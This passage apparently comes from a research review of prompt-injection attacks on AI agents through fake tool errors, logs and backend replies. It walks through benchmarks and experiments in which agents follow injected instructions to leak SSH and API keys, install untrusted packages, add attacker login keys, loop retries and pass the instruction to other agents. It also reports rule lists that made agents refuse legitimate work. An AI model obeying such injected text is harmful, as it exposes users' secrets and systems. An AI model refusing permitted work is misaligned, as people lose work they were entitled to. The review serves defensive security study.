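The passkey claim is harder to defend. Given the same request, a conventional agent would call the lookup tool for Emma, receive John's passkey, copy it into a database query, and report John's doors. The only difference is that in code-execution mode the program, rather than the model, copies the passkey.

The model sees the passkey, so it could notice a problem, but it would have little evidence of one because a passkey is an arbitrary string that does not show whose it is. Models often accept false results even when they have good reason not to. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search tool and rewrote the search results to support a plausible but false answer. On average, the models repeated the false answer in 68.0% of cases, and in 56.4% of cases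 where they had answered the question correctly without searching. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, accepted the false answer about half the time on a smaller set of questions.

Yang and colleagues also ran a test that resembles the passkey attack more closely. On 54 tasks, six models had to retrieve a fact with one tool and then use it in a calculation with another. The agents solved more than 98% of the tasks when the tools returned correct results, but only 19.8% to 26.2%, depending on the tools, when both returned false ones. Because the calculation was also corrupted, the test does not isolate the effect of the false lookup. Still, the agents adopted the retrieved falsehood about half the time or more, even on items they could answer correctly without tools. The models also accepted false results more readily on subjects they were less likely to know, which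 is relevant to the passkey attack because no model knows Emma's passkey in advance.

A narrower version of the claim could be right. If a tool result contained fragments of query language, a program might insert them into a query without any model reading them first, whereas a conventional agent would read the result and might detect the injection. Felendler and colleagues did not test this case, which would be a true example of P3.2.

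A conventional agent's model also reads error messages and can respond by calling a tool, so the argument about the exception fails. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, part of the documentation for the protocol's TypeScript SDK, explains that the SDK catches almost any exception a tool raises and returns the message to the model in an ordinary tool result marked as an error.

fredericbarthelet's proposal aimed to let models correct their mistakes "without human intervention", so a conventional agent that follows the impossible session instruction could also retry many times before anyone looked.

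Other researchers have successfully used fake errors against agents that call tools one at a time. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) gives an example in which an error from a tool for looking up medical articles leads the agent to read a user's personal information and save the user's phone number to a location the attacker chose.

Patel and Pai (2026), in *VATS*, tested the idea on four newer models from four companies. They gave each model five tools, including one that searches code and one that sends email. The search tool returned a fake error with an instruction to email workspace data to the attacker. The first version of the message worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 but failed on GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-Coder. After one round of changes to its wording and structure, at least one version worked on every model. Across all the versions, about 40 per model, compliance averaged 67% for GLM-5.1,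 65% for Qwen3-Coder, 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23% for GPT-5.5. These rates include responses that proposed the email in text without sending it, but more than 80% of all responses contained an actual tool call.

These results contradict the claim that only code-execution agents are vulnerable to instructions in an exception. It is also hard to attribute the attacks' success to architecture alone, since compliance varied almost threefold between models in the same simple agent. The percentages depend on which messages Patel and Pai tried, and they are not direct evidence about GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

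Whether the attack succeeds also depends on the rest of the runtime. Patel and Pai sent the same messages to two commercial products, Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Neither complied, and both identified the instruction as an attempt to steal data. Patel and Pai attribute this to the products' instruction files and rules for user approval. Both products could also search code in other ways, so the tool's failure did not seriously hinder them. Felendler and colleagues used a research agent, and an exception that worked on it might fail on a commercial product with similar protections.

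Code execution could still make either attack worse, since a program can do more before anyone intervenes. If the false passkey went into a program that looped over every employee, one bad tool could corrupt hundreds of answers before any of them reached the model. Anthropic also describes agents that save working code as functions for later tasks. An agent that saved p₂ could create another administrator the next time it used the function, even if the database tool no longer raised the exception. Felendler and colleagues did not test repeated or saved programs.

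To measure how much risk code execution adds, researchers would need to test both designs with the same models, tools, permissions and error text, and report the number of trials. Felendler and colleagues had already run both designs for their performance comparison.

### Repeating the experiment

Felendler and colleagues say they have released their agent, the malicious servers, their defences and scripts that launch each attack. The scripts run in containers on an ordinary computer and mainly need access to OpenAI's models, so other researchers could measure the missing success rates cheaply. Later work has cited the security findings without necessarily testing them. Rai, for example, refers to the "larger attack surface" that Felendler and colleagues reported, but measured cost, speed and task success.

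Little time remains to repeat the attacks on the original models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in its standard API on 14 January 2027, though it may sell some developers dedicated access after that. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both. Running the scripts on GPT-6 Luna and on other companies' models would show whether the exception attack still works on the agents people are building now.

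## Benchmarks of fake error messages across many models

Felendler and colleagues showed that an exception can lead an agent to create an administrator account, but they did not report how often this happens. Benchmarks measure success rates by running a fixed set of attacks on many models inside the same agent. Keeping the attacks fixed makes the models comparable, but the rates can understate the danger from an attacker who rewords a message after it fails, as Patel and Pai did.

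### MCP Security Bench and its false errors

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, first released in October 2025, tests agents that call tools one at a time through MCP. The researchers altered 304 working tools from public MCP servers to produce 405 malicious ones. They combined these with 65 ordinary user tasks and six attacker goals to create about 2,000 attack instances of twelve types, which they ran on ten models. Because the tools actually run, the researchers could check the computer afterwards for effects such as a stopped process or a changed phone number in a file.

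In the "false error" attack, a tool returns an error message instead of its normal result. According to the message, the agent can get the result only by following certain instructions, such as to add an access key to a file, copy a phone number from a personal record or stop a running process. The tool fails on every call. In a combined version, the tool's description also contains the instructions, in a note made to look as if it came from the user, so the agent reads them both before it calls the tool and after the call fails.

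A few months earlier, in May 2025, *Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025), a post for the security company CyberArk, demonstrated the idea with a calculator tool that had an ordinary description. When the model called the tool, it returned an error message with a request for the user's private SSH key, a secret file that can give access to other computers. The model read the key with another tool and included it in its next call to the calculator, which then returned the correct sum and so hid the theft. This attack is the counterpart of the regeneration loop for tool calls, because the error changed what the model sent on its second attempt.

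In Kosman's second example, the tool's own code contained nothing malicious, and the fake error came from the weather service it contacted. A developer who inspected the tool would have found nothing wrong, and the service could wait for signs of real use before returning the error. Kosman gave no success rates. The MSB researchers credit their version of the attack to another 2025 work, an analysis of MCP security by Guo and colleagues.

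### Success rates by model

The table compares false errors with the other attacks that MSB delivers through a tool's response. In user impersonation, the response is disguised as a new message from the user. In tool transfer, the response directs the agent to a replacement tool, which requests the model's name. In retrieval injection, a legitimate tool reads a file containing the attacker's hidden instructions. The last two columns show results for a poisoned description, alone and combined with a false error. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

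| Model | False error | User impersonation | Tool transfer | Retrieval injection | Poisoned description | Description and false error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0 | 35.1 | 23.8 | 0 | 4.9 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.1 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 0 | 4.9 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.2 | 63.9 | 70.0 | 0 | 0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.6 | 68.6 | 16.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 25.9 | 34.1 | 8.8 | 15 | 2.1 | 26.2 |
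| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 0 | 52.5 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.3 | 65.6 | 76.3 | 75 | 18.4 | 77.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 65.9 | 46.9 | 87.5 | 40 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.9 | 91.8 | 93.8 | 40 | 2.6 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 75.0 | 30 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Average | 39.2 | 45.7 | 53.8 | 20 | 20.2 | 52.9 |

False errors succeeded in 39.2% of cases on average, but the rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5 to 85.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Judging by the percentages, each model had about 300 trials for false errors and only 20 for retrieval injection, so the rates in the retrieval column are rough.

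The MSB paper concludes that combined attacks reinforce each other. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, never followed the poisoned description alone and followed the false error alone in 27.2% of cases, but the two together succeeded in 66.2%. For Qwen3 8B, however, adding the poisoned description to the false error cut the success rate from 66.6% to 22.1%. GPT-5's rate rose to 49.2% with both, but the description alone reached 48.9%, so the false error added almost nothing.

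The 39.2% figure also applies only when the agent calls the malicious tool and has no working version of it. In another test, the researchers placed a malicious tool beside a working one with a similar name, and its false errors succeeded in only 14.6% of cases. When they instead added advertising to the malicious tool's description, the success rate was 30.4%.

### A score for security and usefulness

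An agent that refused every tool call would resist every attack but do no work. The MSB researchers therefore combine security and usefulness in a score called Net Resilient Performance (NRP):

NRP = PUA × (1 − ASR)

ASR is the attack success rate, and PUA, or performance under attack, is the share of user tasks that the agent completes while under attack. Across all attack types, GPT-5 had a PUA of 84.33% and an ASR of 37.17%, so its NRP is 0.8433 × (1 − 0.3717), or about 53.0%, the highest of the ten models. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a slightly higher PUA of 86.37%, but its ASR of 60.94% reduced its NRP to 33.7%.

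The score is of little use for judging false errors. A tool that always fails cannot help the agent finish the task, so the researchers report no PUA for false errors, user impersonation, or either one combined with a poisoned description. The average PUA therefore covers eight attack types, while the average ASR covers all twelve.

This mismatch can change which model looks better. The researchers prefer Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-4o-mini because it scores 32.6% against 29.8%. Recalculating both scores from only the eight attack types that have a PUA gives about 35.5% for Llama and 40.0% for GPT-4o-mini. But those eight types leave out most of the attacks that GPT-4o-mini is worst at resisting. For a developer concerned about fake errors, the success rate for that attack is more useful than either combined score.

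### Are stronger models easier to attack?

MSB reports that more capable models are more vulnerable. It argues that carrying out an attack takes the same tool-calling and instruction-following skills as an ordinary task. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest PUA and the highest ASR. MSB also tested Qwen3 8B with and without its thinking mode, in which the model reasons in writing before it acts. Thinking raised its PUA from 51.2% to 65.0% and its ASR from 47.2% to 57.1%. This comparison is the paper's best evidence because the model's size and architecture stayed the same, but it comes from one small model.

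Part of the correlation comes from how success is measured. In one attack, a malicious tool takes the model's name as an extra argument. A single call both completes the user's task and leaks the name, so PUA and ASR are almost identical for every model.

For false errors, nine of the models roughly fit the claim, but GPT-5 does not. It completed more tasks than any model except DeepSeek-V3.1, yet false errors succeeded against it least often. Larger models were not more vulnerable than smaller ones in the same family. The attack success rates were 19.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 17.1% for the 70B version, and 66.6% for Qwen3 8B and 25.9% for Qwen3 30B.

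Results from 2026 do not support a general rule that more capable models are more vulnerable. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 software tasks, with instructions planted in files, archives and terminal output. The attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, with rates of 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. Across 16 models, attack success had a weak negative correlation (−0.28) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This is the opposite of the MSB claim, although neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.4 was among the 16.

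The gap between GPT-5's 26.3% here and its 1.3% on false errors suggests that the form of an attack matters a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of the task and carried them out along with the rest of it. MSB's error message contains a blunt demand, which GPT-5 may have recognised more easily as an attack.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on injections found on real web pages. Small models were the most vulnerable, at 4.2%, compared with 1.2% for large models and 0.6% for closed-source ones. The rates are low partly because some models failed to produce any usable output.

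*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on malicious tools offered by web pages. Of five attacks that relied on a tool's description, three were less successful on the newer models and two were equally successful on both groups. Two other attacks, which only needed the tool to be present, worked nearly every time on both groups.

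Some very capable models do follow error messages more literally. Xu and Wu tested harmless errors about an expired login, some of which told the agent to run a terminal command. The agent had no terminal, but it had a login tool. Adding the command to the error reduced the share of tasks completed by 18 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by 69 for GPT-6 Astra, which usually stopped and left the problem to the user. Stopping is a failure, but it is far less dangerous than creating an administrator. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026), no GPT-6 or Claude 5.5 model attempted an unauthorised action when given false recovery advice.

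### Instructions in cloud logs

Applications usually log their exceptions, including any user input that caused them. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested whether an agent that reads such logs to diagnose problems would run commands planted in them. An attacker can plant a command by sending the application input that makes it fail, without access to the company's cloud account.

LogJack has 32 malicious log entries and similar records, plus ten harmless ones for comparison. Six of the malicious records try to make the agent run the attacker's code. Shah gave eight models tools for reading the records and running commands, and tested each record five times under each of three sets of instructions. The test software intercepted the commands, so none of them ran.

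Shah counted how often a model's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one, and how often the model issued any dangerous command. The table gives the results when the agent was told it could investigate and fix problems.

| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless records | Attacker's code, of 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 29 |
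| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 22 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 8 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often with harmless records as with malicious ones, so its 15.6% rate is not evidence that the attacks made it more dangerous overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued none with harmless records, but its rate with malicious ones was 19.4%. It never used the planted command, but the malicious records apparently led it to devise dangerous commands of its own.

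Recognising an attack did not always prevent damage. Sonnet identified the injection in 71.9% of trials, more often than most of the other models, and still issued those commands. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system. Disguise also affected whether a model obeyed. GPT-4o resisted one openly marked attack in all five trials but obeyed another in all five when the log included a reference to an invented company procedure.

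When Shah told the agents to report their findings without fixing anything, Llama 3.3 70B still issued the planted command in 30.0% of trials, but no other model exceeded 1.9%. Shah calculated the confidence intervals as if all 160 trials per model were independent. The trials are five repeats of 32 records, so the results are less certain than the intervals suggest.

### Instructions printed by a script

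A program can also return hostile text without failing. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use third-party "skills", packages of instructions, scripts and other files for a particular kind of work. In one case, the user asks for a summary of diagnostic tests on a web application. The skill's script prints the test results along with an unrelated instruction about what to write in the summary. Some agents followed the instruction, while others identified it as an injection and reported only the results.

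This case resembles an attack through an exception because the text comes back from a program the agent has just run. However, the script came with the skill, and obeying its output spoiled only a summary. AgentTrap has 91 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones. Zhuang and colleagues do not give a separate success rate for printed instructions, but the agents resisted prompt injection better than most other kinds of attack, so the totals below may overstate the danger of printed text.

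With a minimal set of tools, attacks succeeded in 75 of the 91 tasks against Kimi K2.6 and in 17 against Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Sonnet ran inside Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, successful attacks rose to 33, but explicitly blocked attacks also rose, from 30 to 56. Among tasks where the attack either succeeded or was explicitly blocked, the success rate was 36% with the minimal tools and 37% in Claude Code. Successful attacks seem to have increased mainly because more tasks had a clear outcome, though Sonnet may have silently resisted the attack in some of the unclear cases.

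Nguyen and colleagues also found that results depend on the runtime. They took attacks that had succeeded in a simple agent and repeated them in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, where 102 of 456 succeeded again. Some of this drop could be chance, because they had run each attack only once before selecting the successes, and some of those attacks would probably have failed if repeated in the original agent.

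### From tool calls to generated programs

MSB measures whether a model obeys an error message when choosing its next tool call. In LogJack, the model writes a command, but the error comes from an application the model didn't write. Neither benchmark tests whether a model that receives an error from its own program includes the attacker's action in the revised program.

The INFUSE agent comes closest, because it acts only by writing commands for Bash, a language for controlling a computer. A Bash command can be a small program, and the attacker's text can arrive in its output, including error traces. But the overall success rates combine these attacks with instructions placed in files and archives, so they don't measure code injection through error messages alone.

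The rate in code-execution mode could be lower or higher than in these tests. A generated program can catch an exception and continue, in which case the attacker's text may never reach the model. If the text does reach the model and the model follows it, the next program it writes can carry out the whole attack in one run, whereas an MSB agent has chances to stop between calls.

MSB also counts success per task, and its false-error tool repeats the instruction every time the agent calls it. The results therefore do not show whether models obey the first error or comply only after several. Limiting the number of retries, as Rai's runtime does, would prevent many of these attacks only if models usually comply late.

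## Controlled experiments on instructions placed in error messages

Two studies from late 2026 gave agents false repair advice just after a failure, with opposite results. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents carried out an attacker's instructions in 2,845 of 3,000 trials. Retinraj tested newer models, and none proposed an unauthorised action.

### A backend that returns a false remedy

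Fu and colleagues study software projects in which different people control different parts. In their experiment, one developer runs the backend, which stores the application's data, and another uses a coding agent to repair a failing test that calls it. The attacker controls the backend. When the agent runs the test, the backend returns an error with a false remedy, such as an instruction to send it a private key before retrying. The backend may properly report its own failures, but it has no authority over the second developer's files, keys or shell. The attack works if the agent treats advice about those things as part of the diagnosis.

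They call this delivery "direct" because a live service produces the text during the task and nobody has to plant it beforehand. The attack is still indirect prompt injection by the usual definition.

The test used the same to-do list application built in Python, Go, Java and Rust. The backend behaved normally until the agent made a particular request or failed a particular check. Five models ran in mini-swe-agent, a small research agent that issues shell commands, with no step limit and no human approval. This setup is closer to the regeneration loop than the false errors in MCP Security Bench are, because the agent responds to a failure by writing new commands.

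Of the ten attacks, one traps the agent in a long series of retries. Five collect or send out information: the machine's network address, its user accounts, its network configuration, an SSH key and an API key (a password for an online service). Four change the developer's environment by installing an untrusted package, deleting the agent's history, loosening file permissions or adding a key that lets the attacker log in. The keys were fake and the addresses were local. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the action, not if it just described the action or printed the command.

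Fu and colleagues ran each attack 15 times for every combination of language and model, which makes 600 trials per model.

| Model | Successful attacks, of 600 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 594 | 99.0% |
| Codestral-2508 | 585 | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 575 | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-coder | 573 | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 518 | 86.3% |

The programming language made almost no difference, with averages between 94.3% and 95.9%. The action mattered more. The agents looked up the network address, installed the package and deleted the history in every trial, and they sent out the SSH key in 294 of 300. They completed the retry loop in 85.3% of trials and added the attacker's login key in 80.3%. GPT-5.4-mini accounted for more than half of the failures on both of these actions.

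The 3,000 trials repeat ten messages, lightly adapted to each language, so they are good evidence that these messages work reliably, but not that most messages of this kind would. Some of the actions are also mild. An agent might look up a network address while debugging even if nobody had suggested it.

### The same text in three places

The study's most informative experiment varied where the attack message appeared. Fu and colleagues chose three attacks (collecting account information, sending out the API key and loosening file permissions) and wrote one message for each. They placed the same text in a debugging document that existed before the task, in a log of the current failure, or in the backend's reply to the agent's own failed request. The user's task always directed the agent to the message, so the text reached the model in every condition. The application, the agent and the test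 for success stayed the same. Each cell of the table covers 45 trials, 15 for each attack.

| | Document | Log | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4 (8.9%) | 16 (35.6%) | 42 (93.3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 (2.2%) | 26 (57.8%) | 44 (97.8%) |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. If the trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini is about 2% to 21% for the document and about 82% to 99% for the reply. Both models sent out the API key in 14 of 15 trials when the instruction came in a reply, and in none when it was in the document. A filter that checks only the text, and not its source, would have to give the same result for all three placements.

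The reason the reply was so effective is less clear. The researchers wrote each text as an error message attributed to the test software, describing a failure in the test setup and giving one acceptable next step. That content fits a reply to a failed test but is out of place in an older document, where a model could reasonably treat it as a record of somebody else's problem. The experiment therefore changes the text's plausibility along with its location. Repetition may contribute too, because a live backend can return the message after every retry, whereas an agent may read a document only once. To separate location from plausibility, researchers could write one text to suit each of the three places and test every text in every place.

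Patel and Pai made a similar comparison in the study that tested fake errors from a code search tool. They also put the attacker's instruction into results that reported success. The four models obeyed an average of 16.7% of these results, while only two of the four (50%) obeyed the first fake error. Qwen3-Coder showed the opposite pattern, obeying two of the three successful results and ignoring the error. Patel and Pai suggest that errors carry an implied authority and prompt the model to start correcting something, but they admit this is speculative.

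In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found that placement affects models' behavior even without an attacker. They gave 13 open models a failed tool call and genuine advice about it, varying where the advice appeared and whether the failed call stayed in the conversation. Their software always produces the same output for the same input, so random variation could not explain a change in a model's next action. Llama models often stopped working when the advice replaced the failed call, but not when the call remained and the advice followed in a new user message. No single arrangement was best for every model. These findings support the result on attacks only indirectly, because the advice was genuine and the largest model tested has 70 billion parameters.

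### Commercial coding agents

Fu and colleagues repeated the Python attacks on two commercial products. By default, both could run commands and contact the test services without approval. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4-mini, carried out 92 of 150 attacks (61.3%), compared with 127 (84.7%) for the same model in mini-swe-agent. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, carried out 88 (58.7%), compared with 147 (98.0%) for that model in mini-swe-agent.

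The results varied by attack. Codex and Claude Code both looked up the network address and deleted the history in every trial, and neither ever loosened the permissions or added the attacker's login key. Codex sent out the SSH key in 14 of 15 trials and Claude Code in nine.

The products' resistance depended partly on wording, apparently because they reacted to how suspicious a request sounded as well as to the action itself. The researchers reworded the three attacks that the products had resisted most, keeping the same goals but using more general language. On Codex, the attack that collected account information then succeeded in 11 of 15 trials, up from 2. In the other five combinations of attack and product, successes rose from 0 to between 5 and 7 of 15.

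Codex resisted every fake error when Patel and Pai tested it, but it was running the stronger GPT-5.5. Instructions hidden in ordinary material also seem to work less well on these products. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) placed them in emails, files and web pages, where they succeeded in 7 of 30 cases on Codex with GPT-5.4 and 5 of 30 on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those attacks differed in content as well as placement, so the comparison is rough.

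### What a live source can add

In the retry attack, the backend returns a message claiming that repeated failures are normal and that the agent must keep rebuilding and retesting until it reaches a set number of attempts. The table gives the tokens used when the attack succeeded.

| Model | Ordinary task | 50 retries | 100 retries | Increase at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5,500 | 1.23 million | 2.7 million | 491 times |
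| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6,200 | 1.46 million | 3.5 million | 561 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5,100 | 1.60 million | 4.0 million | 783 times |
| Qwen3-coder | 3,700 | 1.88 million | 4.9 million | 1,340 times |
| Codestral-2508 | 9,500 | 13.2 million | 45.0 million | 4,755 times |

Doubling the retries more than doubled the cost, probably because the agent sends the whole growing conversation to the model at each step. If the conversation starts at b tokens and each retry adds c, then N retries with one model call each use Nb + cN(N − 1)/2 tokens, and the second term grows roughly with the square of N. A low retry limit in the runtime would end the loop almost immediately.

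A live backend can also adapt to what the agent has done. Fu and colleagues programmed one to issue three instructions, each after the agent had obeyed the previous one, ending with the theft of credentials. The agent completed all three stages in all 45 runs, 15 on each of three models. In another test, the first agent copied the instruction into a new test interface. A second agent, which shared no history with the first, ran that interface, obeyed the instruction and copied it again. With each of the three models, the instruction survived all five handovers that the researchers tried. When ten separate agents used the same malicious backend, it compromised between 8.5 and 9.9 of them on average, depending on the model.

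### Warnings and rules in the system prompt

The researchers tested two additions to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. One was a general warning that command output, test failures and tool results may contain unsafe instructions. The other was a list of forbidden actions, such as reading secrets, sending out local information, changing permissions and repeating a task a prescribed number of times. They paired each attack with a legitimate request, such as installing a package the project needed, that reached the agent through the same failing test. The table gives the number of actions completed in 150 trials.

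| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacks | Claude Sonnet 4.5, legitimate | GPT-5.4-mini, attacks | GPT-5.4-mini, legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 142 (94.7%) | 150 (100%) | 99 (66.0%) | 133 (88.7%) |
| List of forbidden actions | 9 (6.0%) | 91 (60.7%) | 17 (11.3%) | 31 (20.7%) |

The warning had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It stopped GPT-5.4-mini from retrying in a loop and from installing the untrusted package, but the model never installed the legitimate package either.

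The list stopped most attacks, but Fu and colleagues wrote it with those attacks in mind and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it. It also stopped a lot of legitimate work. Neither model would add a harmless item through the application's own interface, which was the legitimate request paired with the API key theft. GPT-5.4-mini loosened file permissions for the attacker in 9 of 15 trials but made the legitimate change in only two. The exception was the rule against prescribed repetition, which stopped every retry loop while both models still did the single rebuild that the legitimate request called for. That rule worked because the repetition itself distinguishes the attack from the legitimate request.

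Some of those refusals may have been right. Two of the legitimate requests, both from error messages, were to add a login key for an automated system and to let every user on the machine write to a shared folder. A careful developer might prefer an agent that asks before doing either, so the figures probably overstate how much useful work the rules would prevent.

### An action that may already have happened

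Retinraj studied a different kind of failure, in which an agent sends an invoice, creates a ticket or charges a payment, and the call times out. The action may not have happened, may have gone through with only the confirmation lost, or may still be in progress. The agent has tools to check the status, repeat the action or reverse it.

The error text is either neutral, stating only that the outcome is unknown, or malicious. The malicious versions contain advice to use a different destination, act on a different record, reverse the action, or repeat it under a new operation key. The service uses the operation key to recognise repeated requests, so repeating a request under a new key can create a second invoice.

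Retinraj separately records what the agent proposed, what the runtime decided and what changed as a result. Suppose the client has already received the invoice, and the agent then follows the false advice and sends another to the attacker. A test that checks only whether the client's invoice exists would count this as a success. When Retinraj rescored 12 earlier runs of an older Qwen model, the number of tasks counted as properly completed fell from ten to eight for this reason.

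Looking only at effects can also hide bad behaviour. To check the scoring, Retinraj used a script that always proposed the harmful action. It proposed reversing an operation in 18 runs, but this changed something in only six because the operation had not yet gone through in the other 12. A real model that behaved this way would have obeyed the attacker in all 18. Proposals also matter when judging a defence, which deserves no credit for preventing harm if the model proposed nothing harmful.

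### No harmful proposals

The main attack test ran GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on every combination of 12 tasks, three hidden states and three styles of malicious advice, which made 108 malicious episodes (complete runs) per model. One style imitated the service's own data format, one looked like a routine change of destination, and one added more advice to later tool results. No model proposed an unauthorised action or a new operation key in any of the 324 episodes. Retinraj then ran the same tasks in Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. These models made no such proposal in another 324 malicious episodes, and Opus made none in a separate set of 288 episodes, half of them malicious.

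The true rate could be above zero even if no successes were observed. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 2.7% for the 108 episodes of one model. But those episodes start from only 36 different situations, because the model receives the same text in all three hidden states until it checks the status. With n = 36, the limit rises to 8.0%.

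A more serious problem is the lack of a positive control, a model that does follow the instructions in the messages. Without one, the result could mean that the models are resistant or that the messages are weak. Retinraj tried to include a Qwen model and two older GPT models, but the hosting service refused access. In the earlier Qwen runs, the model sent the invoice to the wrong recipient in both unprotected attacks, but those runs covered only one task. Retinraj therefore does not claim that the newer models resist error messages in general.

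### Lost work and unsafe retries

Malicious text may still have stopped one model from finishing its work. The original tasks asked for exactly one action, and the models often failed to retry even when the first attempt had no effect. In 72 episodes of this kind with each text, GPT-6 Luna recovered correctly nine times after a neutral error and once after a malicious one. Retinraj then added a sentence explaining that "exactly one" referred to the final result, not the number of attempts, and Luna's successes rose to 70 and 62, respectively. With either wording, Luna's success rate was 11.1 percentage points lower after a malicious error than after a neutral one. This gap disappeared when the task included a step-by-step recovery procedure. GPT-6.1 Sol showed no such gap in this experiment.

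The evidence for this effect is weak. The p-values are 0.02 and 0.04 if each matched pair of episodes is independent, but 0.06 and 0.38 when Retinraj groups the episodes that share a message template.

Retinraj also examined rules that a runtime could apply to retries. "Keyed retry" permits only the action the user requested and always substitutes the original operation key. A stricter gate rejects a new key and refuses any retry until a status check has reported that the action did not happen. No model proposed anything harmful in the live episodes, so those episodes could not show whether the rules stop attacks. Retinraj therefore simulated every sequence of up to four tool calls, a total of 25,209 sequences for each rule and type of service.

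Both rules prevented every unauthorised effect, but their protection against duplicates depended on the service. If the service reserves a key as soon as the first request arrives, neither rule allows a duplicate. If it only checks new requests against completed ones, keyed retry can produce a second invoice while the first is still in progress. The gate prevents this unless the status check wrongly reports that nothing has happened. In six episodes, a real agent, GPT-6 Luna, repeated an action after learning that the first attempt was still in progress. The runtime refused five of these retries and the service recognised the sixth as a duplicate, so a record of final effects alone would not have shown any of them.

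### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies had no models in common, and the experiments differed in several other ways. Newer models are an obvious explanation for the difference in results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* attributes the 3.77% rate to GPT-5.6 Sol and gives 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the rate of success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. None of these figures measures injection through error messages separately, and OpenAI trained Astra against the same family of automated attackers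 that it used in the test.

The age of the model cannot explain everything, because GPT-5.6 Luna followed hidden instructions more often in one setting than in another. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 hidden instructions found on GitHub to five models, and Luna carried out eight. If its rate were 2.7% in every setting, it would have carried out about one. GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude 5.5 models carried out none, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave no answer in 16 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 gave none in 22.

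The tasks also differed in how clearly they stated what the agent was allowed to do. Retinraj's tasks specified the action, the record and the destination, so the malicious advice openly contradicted the user. In the other study, the agent had to get a test to pass, and the task left unclear whether the agent could install packages or send data to do so. The best evidence that this matters is that the list of forbidden actions reduced the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 98.0% to 6.0%, with much the same attacks. Shah saw a similar drop for most models after telling agents to report problems without fixing them.

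The user's request can affect whether an agent carries out an attack, even without an explicit rule. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested attacks hidden in a project's test files. Codex with GPT-5.4 carried out 51.3% of them when asked to run the tests, but 5.0% when asked to fix a bug.

Retinraj's main attack test also gave the agent the step-by-step recovery procedure, which left little room for other advice. That procedure does not fully explain the results either. In 144 malicious episodes where the task included only the sentence about "exactly one", GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol recovered correctly in 134 and proposed nothing unauthorised in any. However, these episodes used the simpler original messages.

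The difference between structured tools and an open shell probably explains less. A shell allows many more kinds of harm, but Retinraj's agents already had the tools to do what the attacker wanted. They could redirect an invoice by changing just one value in an ordinary call. Patel and Pai's agents also had a few structured tools, and two of the four models followed the instructions in about two-thirds of the fake errors.

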